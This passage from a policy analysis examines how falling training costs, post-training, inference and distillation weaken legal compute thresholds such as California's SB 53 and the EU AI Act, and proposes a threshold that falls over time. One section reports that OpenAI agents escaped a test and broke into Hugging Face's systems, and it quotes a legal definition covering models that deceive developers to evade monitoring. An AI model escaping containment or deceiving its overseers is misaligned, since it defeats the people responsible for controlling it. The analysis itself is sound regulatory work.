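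Davidson asks whether AI systems that improve AI software could set off a runaway acceleration, and he concludes that scale dependence matters little for this question. He reasons that AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, at roughly the scale they are working at, so the scale changes little between measurements. Scale dependence matters more for a legal threshold because the reference ability stays fixed for years. As the compute needed for that ability falls from 10^26 toward 10^23, methods that depend on scale save less and less. The formula with a constant g therefore overestimates the fall, and the error grows with time.

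The results also make it risky to assume that past efficiency gains will continue at the same rate. Much of the measured gain came from one design change, which developers had completed well before any of these laws existed and cannot repeat. Future gains will have to come from other changes. They may come at a similar rate, but the long historical average is weak evidence that they will.

### The 2026 acceleration in OpenAI's loss data

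In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

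The data are not sufficient to calculate g, so they do not show that efficiency now improves seven times as fast as before. Loss depends on effective compute, which is efficiency multiplied by actual compute. Calculating g would also require knowing how much actual compute was used for each model and how much the loss on this sample falls for each tenfold increase in compute.

A made-up value for the second quantity shows why both matter. If each tenfold increase in effective compute lowers the loss by 0.1, the old rate of decline corresponds to effective compute growing by a factor of about 1.7 a year, and the new rate to a factor of about 36. The growth factor depends exponentially on the slope, so a sevenfold steeper slope raises it by much more than sevenfold. If OpenAI increased its actual compute tenfold over the same year, efficiency would account for the remaining factor of 3.6, which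 is close to the older estimates. If it only doubled its actual compute, efficiency would have improved eighteenfold.

There is some reason to think that much of it came from compute. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and ran several larger training runs in quick succession. On that account, the slow decline before 2026 was as unusual as the fast one after it. The user offers this as the default explanation without claiming to have established it, but it fits the observation by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although almost three years separate them. GPT-5.2 was clearly more capable, so most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from training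 after the pretraining stage.

Mowshowitz also lists technical doubts. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. OpenAI concedes that the sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz thinks is unlikely but possible.

Broader measures of capability show no similar break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation that METR researchers proposed in a lightly reviewed note. They hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs, so a model with a much better loss may perform only a little better once both models have time to reason. The loss data give a regulator good reason to suspect that g has risen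 at one company, but they don't provide a new value to use in the formula.

### Wider access and better performance

Efficiency gains help everyone who trains models, but in different ways. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, which lets more developers afford to reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, which lets each developer reach a higher level with the resources it already has.

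The access effect can be large. At $2.95 per H100-hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $205 million. If rental prices stayed the same, three years of better methods would cut the cost of the same ability to $7.6 million at g = 3, or to just under $1 million at g = 6. Pilz, Heim and Brown also count cheaper hardware as part of compute efficiency. If chips kept improving by 49% a year, the two costs would instead be about $2.3 million and $290,000.

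The performance effect keeps the leaders ahead. A follower with one-hundredth of a leader's training compute, using the same methods, would reach the leader's present ability after 4.2 years at g = 3, or 2.6 years at g = 6, even if its compute never grew. By then the leader will have had the same efficiency gains and will probably have bought far more compute, which would leave the follower further behind the frontier than it is now.

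Both figures assume that the follower learns the leader's methods, which takes time when laboratories keep them secret. Methods eventually spread through publication, departing employees and independent discovery, but a secret method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of three may for a while benefit only the firm that holds it. Ability also spreads more slowly because methods that help the largest training runs may do little for small ones.

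Pilz, Heim and Brown expect the largest investors in compute to discover new and possibly dangerous abilities first, with other developers reaching them later. They therefore want the large investors to test their models and share information early, so that governments have time to prepare defenses before the abilities spread. A fixed threshold can support this plan even as efficiency gains weaken it, as long as the large investors' training runs stay above it. Governments would then have warning of each new ability when it first appeared, but the threshold would not cover the smaller developers that acquired it later.

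### Frontier models below 10^26

The leading American developers seldom publish how much compute they use, so it was hard to check whether their training runs do stay above the threshold. Anthropic gave a partial answer on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026). He added that "in many cases they used considerably less".

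In *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum user named backslashN (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, also of Anthropic, clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. That makes it similar to the count in California's law, which adds the compute used for later modifications to that of the original run.

Kaplan gave an upper bound for most models, but outsiders don't know which models he meant or how far below 10^26 they were. McCandlish's clarification, as backslashN reports it, leaves unclear whether Anthropic counted the compute that earlier models used to generate training data, which would matter under the European rules. It also leaves unclear the numerical precision of the operations. Newer chips perform 8-bit operations several times as fast as 16-bit ones, but the laws count each as one operation, so two runs that use the same chips for the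 same time can have very different totals.

Vladimir Nesov, replying in backslashN's thread, guesses that some of the Opus models fell below the threshold and that the larger models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded it. If so, Anthropic's most capable models still count as frontier models in California, and the company would remain a frontier developer, because one sufficiently large training run is enough to qualify. But SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, which excludes models trained with less than 10^26 operations. On Kaplan's figures, the requirement would not apply to most of the Claude models released in 2026, the year the law took effect. The European threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers many of them, unless "considerably less" means less than a tenth of the California threshold.

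The disclosure shows that Anthropic, one of the leading firms, produced frontier models below the threshold, contrary to the expectation that capable models below it would come mainly from firms a little behind the leaders. Laboratories need chips for experiments and for serving customers as well as for final training runs. Kaplan still describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a firm can depend heavily on compute without ever using 10^26 operations on one model.

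A comparison with Grok 4 gives a rough check on g. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train the model, which was released in July 2025. If the best of the Claude models below 10^26 were at least as capable, the compute needed for that level fell by a factor of five or more within 17 months, which makes g at least 3.1. The two companies use different methods, and xAI may have used its compute poorly. Still, the comparison is separate evidence for a g between 3 and 6 rather than at the slow end of the 2024 interval.

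Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had usually been too high. If the same is true of other recent models, estimates of g that rely on those figures are probably too low. His view that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capability also suggests a higher g. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found instead that compute had contributed more, but their data ended in 2023, and efficiency may well have become more important since then.

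backslashN thinks the disclosure undermines any international agreement that depends on monitoring large computing clusters, because clusters that nobody monitors may soon be enough to produce dangerous abilities. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need. He supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods developed in 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of about three. Matching Fable 5.0 would then still take 10^26 operations, and matching its successor would take more. Both the starting figure and the saving are guesses. Even if they are right, one more year at g = 3 would lower the compute needed to match Fable 5.0 to 3.3 × 10^25 operations, so the objection would hold only for a short time.

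### The Hugging Face intrusion and SB 53

SB 53 also failed to cover the best-known AI safety incident of 2026, though apparently not because of its compute threshold. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state found the intrusion did not meet the law's threshold for reporting.

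That threshold is the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law reserves this term for events such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.
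- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

An intrusion into a company's servers that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage meets none of the first three parts. The fourth comes closest, but it requires both deception of the developer and evidence of a higher catastrophic risk. The definition of harm alone therefore excluded the case, regardless of the model's training compute.

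The compute threshold could have been a second obstacle, because all four parts ultimately depend on how the law defines a frontier model or the risks from one. But California's response suggests that officials did not see the threshold as the problem. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asks them to widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control, so that it covers "recently reported incidents from large frontier developers". This wording implies that OpenAI was already subject to the law and that the fault lay in what it had to report. It remains unclear whether the model involved took more than 10^26 operations to train.

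The law's history supports the same reading. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047. That bill started from the same 10^26 operations and added a cost condition, so its compute test was initially no broader than SB 53's, but its definition of an incident was. It included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one had yet been hurt. After the intrusion, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

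Lowering the compute threshold would therefore not have made the Hugging Face intrusion reportable. Improving the definition of an incident would not help with a capable model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations if the definition still applied only to frontier models. The intrusion and Anthropic's disclosure reveal separate gaps in the same law.

California's recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November 2026, about two weeks before Anthropic's disclosure. The Government Operations Agency prepared them with four outside experts and the state's emergency services office. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes the main proposals. The state would set baseline safety standards, and companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies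 would also have to report a wider range of incidents and prepare verified ways to shut their models down. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The shutdown power is for cases in which a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026).

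The governor's summary proposes baseline standards for "all AI developers", a much larger group than the firms that have trained a model above 10^26. Read literally, this means the baseline standards would apply regardless of training compute, so efficiency gains could no longer take a model outside them. The standards could also cover very small developers, whom the existing threshold was meant to spare. The summary also mentions independent oversight for "powerful AI models", which suggests that some duties would still need a cutoff.

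The proposals have no legal force until the Legislature acts on them. The Department of Technology's first review of SB 53's definitions is due sooner, four weeks after Anthropic reported that most of its models for the year fell below the law's compute threshold.

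## Capability that training compute does not count

Lowering the threshold brings models back under regulation if they fell below it because training methods improved, but it does less to address capability that developers and users add outside the main training run. Much of that capability now comes from reinforcement learning after pretraining, extra computation each time someone uses a model, and distillation. Some of this compute counts toward the legal thresholds and some does not, so no single fix covers all of it.

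### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

During reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems such as programming tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Pretraining loss does not reflect this later stage, so the difference in ability between two models with the same loss is a rough measure of what happened after pretraining. A Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists figures for four OpenAI models, including a capability index that appears to be a version of Epoch AI's.

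| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o1 and o3 to work through a long chain of steps before answering. With the same loss as GPT-4o, o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI improved mainly through heavier pretraining, gained only 10. But reasoning models also use more computation per answer, which accounts for part of the 15.5 points. It also accounts for part of the rise in the best scores on Epoch AI's index, which have gone up by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning.

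The training compute behind such gains can be tiny. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a model that matched the reasoning performance of o1-preview, an early version of o1, after fine-tuning on just 1,000 examples. If each example had 5,000 tokens and the developer trained on the set five times, the total would be 25 million tokens, about 1/600,000 of the tokens in a 15-trillion-token pretraining run. Full reinforcement learning takes far more compute. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the model's reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as its pretraining.

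*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning rises with the total budget. The analysis covers budgets only up to 10^21 operations, a ten-thousandth of the European threshold, so the result may not hold for frontier models. If it does hold, reinforcement learning will make up more of the compute that laws count, and this gap will narrow without any amendment to them.

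The European Act and the American state laws already count a developer's own reinforcement learning. Older texts were less clear. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found that Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether fine-tuning counted, and that SB 1047 would have counted it only if the original model was already above the threshold. They proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They based this cutoff on a standard scaling law, by which 14.4% more compute lowers a model's loss by 2%, which they took as the smallest improvement one could reliably detect. The cutoff would exempt people who make small changes to open models. At the end of 2024, one website alone hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama.

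The 15% rule relies on loss, but o1 gained a great deal of ability at about the same loss as GPT-4o. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a fine-tuning method that drastically improved performance with 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute. California's rule, which counts all of a developer's later training, is simpler than the 15% rule and misses less. An operation of reinforcement learning may still add more ability than an operation of pretraining, but a lower threshold can offset that, as it can any other efficiency gain.

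*Continually self-improving AI* argues that post-training can only draw out abilities that the model acquired in pretraining, so pretraining limits what the model can do. If so, that is a reason not to lower the threshold very far. The claim is plausible for post-training on 1,000 examples but less so for long reinforcement learning. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, describes the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which started from a random network with no knowledge of the game and became far stronger than any human player. However, Go has exact rules and a clear winner, which many of the tasks that worry regulators lack.

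### Extra computation when the model is used

Running a trained model is called inference. A user can spend more compute on it by letting the model reason for longer, or by asking for many answers and keeping the best. Ord gives a rule of thumb for what this is worth:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

For a model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude more than) the usual inference compute, the formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model performs almost like one trained with 10^27 operations. The multiplier, 0.7 here, ranges from 0.5 to 1 in the studies behind the rule, so the equivalent training compute could be from 10^26 to 10^28 operations.

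Using 10,000 times as much compute to answer one hard problem is cheap. A model trained with 10^24 operations might have 90 billion parameters, and each token it produces takes about two operations per parameter. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1.8 × 10^14 operations, and 10,000 times as much is 1.8 × 10^18. At the H100 speed and price used earlier, that is about an hour and a quarter of one chip's time, or $3.70. The real cost would be several times higher, because chips usually run less efficiently when producing text than in training. It would still be tiny compared with the roughly $2 billion that a training run of 10^27 operations would cost at the same rental price.

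Extra inference compute can replace training compute only up to a point. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that increasing inference compute by two to three orders of magnitude saves about two orders of magnitude of training compute, after which most abilities level off. In mathematics and programming, five or six orders of magnitude more inference compute can replace three or four of training compute. Ord likewise expects the largest gains on tasks where someone can check the answer, or where a person would need a long time to find it. He adds that developers are quickly raising these limits. OpenAI ran o3 with 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, and performance was still improving.

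None of the thresholds counts users' inference compute. To offset a 10,000-fold increase in that compute, regulators would have to divide the threshold by about 630, which would lower the US threshold from 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^23. Hundreds of models had passed 10^23 by the end of 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. Hardly anyone runs those models with 10,000 times the normal inference compute.

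One proposal is to convert unusually heavy inference into its training equivalent and add it to the total. A model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 1,000 times the usual inference would then count as roughly 10^26. Ord objects that this threshold would regulate dangerous uses, whereas current ones regulate dangerous objects. The same model would be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. The objection seems decisive because developers could no longer know before training whether the law applied, and knowing this in advance was one of the main reasons for choosing compute.

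Ord suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold for all models and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models with the post-training needed to benefit from long reasoning. That condition at least depends on the model, but most leading models now meet it, so in practice the rule would be close to a general threshold of 10^24.

Neither lowering the threshold nor counting compute better would close this gap without unacceptable drawbacks. *Beyond Training* (2026) instead considers rules for inference, and sorts possible mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. It keeps training compute as a preliminary screen. Ord also points out that heavy inference limits how widely anyone can use the resulting ability. If a model needs 100 times as much compute per task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, and someone who steals the model still has to pay for the compute. This gives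 inference rules an advantage, because large-scale misuse would often need a lot of rented hardware, which the company renting it out can see. The advantage may not extend to a single dangerous answer, which might need very little hardware.

Ord wrote in early 2025, when larger pretraining runs were reportedly bringing disappointing gains. Transformer, an AI policy publication, reported Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. That estimate is consistent with the earlier reports, but the sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026 is not. Growth in inference seems to have come on top of growth in training rather than replacing it, so training thresholds remain relevant, but it has become much harder to say how capable a model just below them is.

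### Distillation

A distilled model's training-compute total does not include the compute used to train the larger model it learned from. Pistillo and Villalobos give a rough estimate that reusing an existing model in this way can save up to about 90% of the compute needed for the same ability. In one experiment they cite, distilled models needed 60% less compute than ordinary ones to reach the same performance. In another, the researchers used a fiftieth of the larger model's compute. Several other examples compare model sizes rather than training compute.

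More recent data are broader but don't isolate the effect of distillation. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares the training compute and benchmark scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimates that Microsoft got about 60 times as much performance out of each operation as small developers did. Microsoft trained its small Phi models heavily on text written by larger models, which probably explains part of this advantage. Careful data selection and training aimed at the benchmark could also explain some of it.

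The European rule counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but this may not be enough. Suppose a developer trains a student model of 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens written by the 400-billion-parameter model from the first section:

- Training the student takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 4.8 × 10^22 operations.
- Writing the text takes about 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 operations.
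- The European total is therefore about 8.5 × 10^23, less than a tenth of the threshold, although the teacher took 3.6 × 10^25.

A student model would normally be weaker than its teacher, so leaving it out is often reasonable. This becomes a problem when the student keeps the ability that made the teacher dangerous.

Pistillo and Villalobos offer two remedies. Legislators could divide the threshold by ten for models that learn from other models, which would make it 10^24 in Europe and 10^25 in the United States. The student in the example would still fall just below the European threshold. The law could instead cover any student whose teacher was above the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. This would cover the example, but also a great many harmless models from very small teams, such as the six people who made Orca, one of the distilled models Pistillo and Villalobos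 discuss.

New York's deleted clause was meant to avoid that problem by covering distilled models only if their compute cost at least $5 million. At $2.95 per H100-hour, training the student costs about $100,000, and the total is under $2 million even with the synthetic text, so the clause would not have covered it either. A rule based on the teacher is still the best fix, but it needs an exemption based on the student's capability, because cost is a poor guide to capability.

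A regulator would also have to know which teacher model the developer used. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that governments rely on developers' self-reported compute figures and cannot independently check whether a model has avoided a threshold through distillation. The European Union could still cover a capable student model through the benchmarks and other indicators that the AI Act accepts besides compute, as the law firm Fenwick notes in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*.

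### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, who then headed the research lab of the AI company Cohere, saw gaps like these as a reason to abandon fixed compute thresholds altogether. Her paper *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) calls existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) made the same case more briefly to policymakers. Cohere develops models and had an interest in the outcome, though the argument should be judged on its evidence.

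Hooker's evidence includes efficiency gains. She reports that the best scores on a public leaderboard among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Training compute also does not measure safety training. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can pose very different risks if only one was trained to refuse dangerous requests.

Hooker also doubts that anyone can work out where to set a threshold, because many abilities improve irregularly even when loss falls smoothly. Her example of a badly set threshold is the executive order's lower one for biological models, which one protein model soon exceeded sixfold without clearly being more dangerous than earlier models. She argues that fixed cutoffs work for birth weight or blood alcohol because those quantities and their effects are stable, whereas the relation between compute and performance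 changes from year to year. She would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically, and combine compute with other measures of risk.

Defenders of thresholds accept much of this but argue, as Heim and Koessler do, that compute only needs to serve as a first filter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same position. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that testing every new model instead would require thousands of expensive evaluations, mostly of models that nobody expects to be dangerous, and would hurt start-ups most.

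*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) also argues that the harm from an error depends on what the law requires. If a law only requires developers to register a model, including a harmless model does little damage. A ban on releasing a model would need much better evidence. Like the filter argument, this does not help with dangerous models below the threshold.

For those models, Transformer proposes counting reinforcement learning or inference compute, or covering any model about as capable as one above the threshold. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a May 2024 draft of SB 1047 included such a capability clause, covering models that a developer could expect to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Transformer concedes that this approach is "a bit of a fudge". It also loses much of the original advantage of a compute threshold, because someone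 has to measure or predict a model's capability before knowing whether the law applies.

Later evidence goes against Hooker on the most capable models, at least up to early 2025. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. That compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between the best model in the first part of their data and GPT-4.5. Hooker's comparisons of large and small models also exaggerate her point. She notes that Llama 3 8B easily beats Falcon 180B, which has over 22 times as many parameters. But Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion, so Falcon took only about five times as much training compute.

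Below the frontier, the same data support her. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in performance. The compute needed to reach one fairly low benchmark score fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. Even within one company, and after allowing for release date, some models used compute about 40 times as efficiently as others. A compute threshold therefore worked well for finding the first model with a new ability but poorly for finding later models with the same ability, since they could need much less compute.

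The data end in March 2025, and the researchers calculated compute from parameters and training tokens alone, which leaves out most reinforcement learning and all inference. Since then, even the first half of that conclusion has weakened. The jump from GPT-4o to o1 at equal loss supports Hooker's warning about post-training, and Anthropic's models trained with less than 10^26 operations contradict the defenders' assumption that frontier models always use the most compute. Her complaint that the laws leave compute undefined is somewhat weaker now, because the newer American laws specify that later training counts.

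The argument for using compute thresholds as a filter now depends on regulators being able to regulate models that the filter missed. The European Commission can do this by designating models below 10^25 FLOP, but the American state laws and the FRONTIER Act have no equivalent power.

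## How a threshold that falls over time would work

Designation lets the European Commission bring models below the compute threshold under the rules one at a time. A threshold that ratchets down would be meant to cover those models automatically, by falling fast enough that models with the abilities the legislature originally had in mind stayed covered even as training them took less compute.

### The formula and its parts

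The simplest version applies the decay formula to the law itself:

T(t) = T₀ / g^t

Here T₀ is the threshold on the day the law takes effect, t is the number of years since then, and g is again the yearly gain in efficiency. If the law's value for g is right, models trained with exactly the threshold amount of compute are equally capable, whatever year they are trained in.

A threshold that falls by a factor of g each year takes log 10 / log g years to fall tenfold. If it started at 10^26, it would reach 10^25 after 2.1 years at g = 3 or 1.3 years at g = 6, and 10^24 after twice as long.

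The starting value, T₀, matters because the formula preserves the level of ability it represents, even if that level was badly chosen. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could leave a safety buffer of about a factor of ten for future improvements in post-training, citing estimates that such improvements can be worth 5 to 20 times the original training compute. A legislature worried about what 10^26 operations can produce would then start at 10^25. But if its measure of g already included post-training improvements, the buffer would count some of them twice.

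The law also needs an efficiency index to set g. It could state a number or have an agency calculate one each year from test scores or pretraining loss. The agency would have to decide whose methods to measure. If it measured the best laboratory's methods, the threshold would fall faster than other developers improved, and the law would cover some of their weaker models. If it used published methods, it would underestimate progress at the firms most likely to reach a dangerous ability first. Those firms also have the best data for the index, and they would gain from reporting slow progress.

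A threshold that falls in steps d years apart is too high by a factor of g^d just before each step. At g = 3, the factor is 1.3 for quarterly cuts, 3 for yearly cuts and 9 for cuts every two years. At g = 6, the two-year factor is 36. The FRONTIER Act's reviews would come every two years, and if the bill allowed cuts, its 180-day notice period would add to the delay. A legislature can reduce the largest error to a factor of g^(d/2) by setting each threshold at the right level for the middle of the coming period. With yearly cuts and g = 3, the threshold would then start each year too low by a factor of 1.7 and end it too high by the same factor.

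Most versions would need a floor, a number at which the decline stops, because the formula becomes less accurate as the threshold falls: some efficiency gains appear mainly in large training runs. A floor also limits the damage if the index is wrong. In Europe, the obvious floor is 10^23, where the lighter duties for general-purpose models begin. If the Commission had begun lowering its 10^25 threshold in August 2024, it would reach 10^23 in October 2028 at g = 3, or in early 2027 at g = 6. Every general-purpose model would then have the duties meant for the most advanced ones, unless the Commission lowered the 10^23 figure too.

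A falling threshold also raises the question of which value applies to a model trained before the threshold drops. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations while the threshold is 10^26, and a year later the threshold is 3.3 × 10^25. The law could now cover the old model, but there is little reason it should. The developer used older methods, so the model is still weaker than the ones the threshold was meant to cover. The reasoning behind the formula therefore supports applying the threshold in force when training began. Developers would also prefer this, since they could plan a training run without worrying that the threshold might drop before the run ended.

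### How an error in g grows

The choice of g hardly matters in the first few months, but after five years it determines what kind of law this is.

| g written into the law | Threshold after five years, starting from 10^26 | Cost of a run at that threshold, at $2.95 per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.3 × 10^25 | $27 million |
| 3 | 4.1 × 10^23 | $840,000 |
| 6 | 1.3 × 10^22 | $26,000 |

If the law uses the wrong g, then after t years its threshold is (true g / g in the law)^t times what it should be. Suppose the law assumes 3 and the true value is 6. After five years the threshold is 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP, but the ability it was meant to track takes only 1.3 × 10^22, so a developer could use 32 times that much compute before the law applied. If the law assumes 6 and the true value is 3, the error is just as large in the other direction. The law would then cover a $26,000 training run, which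 many individuals could afford, although a model with that ability would still cost $840,000 to train.

Both mistakes are plausible because estimates of g from past models range from about 3 to about 6, and the uncertainty around the older estimate extends well beyond that range. A formula with a fixed g should therefore not run for five years without correction.

The agency's method of correcting the threshold affects how errors build up. Suppose it estimates the past year's efficiency gain every year and multiplies the estimates together. If each may be off by a factor of 1.5 and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error after five years is a factor of about 2.5. If the estimates are all wrong in the same direction, which is likely when they share a method, the error is a factor of 7.6. The agency could instead measure each year how much compute it takes to reach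 the reference ability, so that last year's mistake doesn't carry over. But this requires someone to keep training models at that level with current methods, or at least to find such models among those that developers release. It also requires a test that, unlike most benchmarks, stays meaningful for years.

### A formula or a regulator's decision

Heim and Koessler distinguish two ways to keep a threshold up to date. The law can set a fixed value and have a regulator change it, as the EU AI Act and the 2023 executive order did, or it can set a value that changes automatically according to a rule. In their examples of the second approach, the threshold follows the largest training run, but a formula that lowers the threshold works the same way.

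An automatic formula would lower the threshold even if nobody acted, which is a considerable advantage given that the European Commission still has not updated its own. Developers would know the threshold for each coming year, and firms would have fewer occasions to lobby against a cut.

The disadvantage is that a formula can account only for what its writers knew. Heim and Koessler think a regulator should be able to adjust even an automatic threshold, because efficiency is only one of the things that affect risk, and because people may learn that some kinds of model are more or less dangerous than they had thought. Under the executive order, they wanted officials to check the threshold at least every couple of months, which is much faster than existing procedures allow. In Europe, a new threshold usually takes three to six months to come into force after the Commission adopts it, so the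 next check would be due before the result of the last one had taken effect.

Combining the two methods seems better than using either alone. The law could lower the threshold each year by a cautious default, say a factor of 2, unless the regulator published reasons for a different number. If the regulator did nothing, the threshold would still fall, whereas under SB 1047 the original threshold would have stayed in force. A default of 2 would probably be too slow, but if the true g were 3, the threshold would be 3.4 times too high after three years, compared with 27 times too high if it had never been changed.

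The regulator would also need a clearer instruction than Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which names increased hardware efficiency as a reason to update the threshold. Heim and Koessler suspect that this reflects a misunderstanding. More efficient hardware makes computation cheaper, which lets more developers train a model with 10^25 operations but does not make that model any more capable or dangerous. That may be a reason to raise the threshold, but a reader of the Act could easily take it, like better algorithms, as a reason to lower it.

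### Whether the number should fall at all

The argument for lowering the threshold is that an ability does not become less dangerous as it gets cheaper to train. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the pathogen is just as deadly whether the model cost $200 million or $1 million to train. The total danger probably grows, since more people can train such a model, including people with no safety staff and no reputation to protect. A fixed threshold stops covering new models with this ability at about the time they begin to spread.

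Heim and Koessler accept the premise but argue that it only sets an upper limit on how fast the threshold needs to fall. Society may become better at coping with a given ability. Malicious actors may become fewer or less interested, though they may also become more numerous. The same models may help defenders as much as attackers, for instance by finding a software flaw before anyone exploits it.

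The argument fits into the formula. Suppose that better defenses let society tolerate h times as much effective compute each year at the same level of risk. The threshold should then follow

T(t) = T₀ × (h / g)^t

With g = 3 and h = 1.5, the threshold should halve every year, and a tenfold cut would take 3.3 years instead of 2.1. If h equals g, the threshold should stay the same, and if h is larger, it should rise. Nobody has measured h, and it surely has no single value. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in days, but vaccines and disease surveillance take much longer. Anthropic (2026) notes in its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for governments, that the most important investments of this kind take years to build. Adaptation to biological threats therefore looks too slow to cancel a tenfold fall in cost every one to two years. It may justify lowering the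 threshold more slowly, but for that risk it does not justify keeping the threshold fixed.

Regulators began covering these models as a precaution, without knowing whether they were dangerous, so Heim and Koessler expect the threshold to rise as testing shows which ones are harmless. This is reasonable as long as the tests are good at finding dangerous abilities. Such testing is difficult because a failed attempt to elicit an ability does not prove that the model lacks it. New evidence can also be a reason to lower the threshold, as when break-ins by AI agents in 2026 gave regulators reasons to worry about models they had thought manageable.

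The remaining objection is that a lower threshold covers more start-ups and academics, who can least afford to comply, and the regulator has to supervise all of them. Heim and Koessler credit Winter and Bullock with the resulting dilemma that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because less compute now produces the same ability, but also a reason to raise it, because more small developers can now reach that ability.

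This dilemma sets the burden of regulation against the danger from what developers become able to do. Better algorithms do not make 10^25 operations cheaper, so on their own they bring few new developers above a fixed threshold. Most of the extra burden comes from lowering the threshold or from cheaper chips. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that a regulator who raises the threshold to spare small developers accepts a higher level of risk for society. That can be the right choice if the rules are expensive to follow and the danger is modest, but it is harder to defend when the law requires only a notification.

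### Ceilings that forbid training

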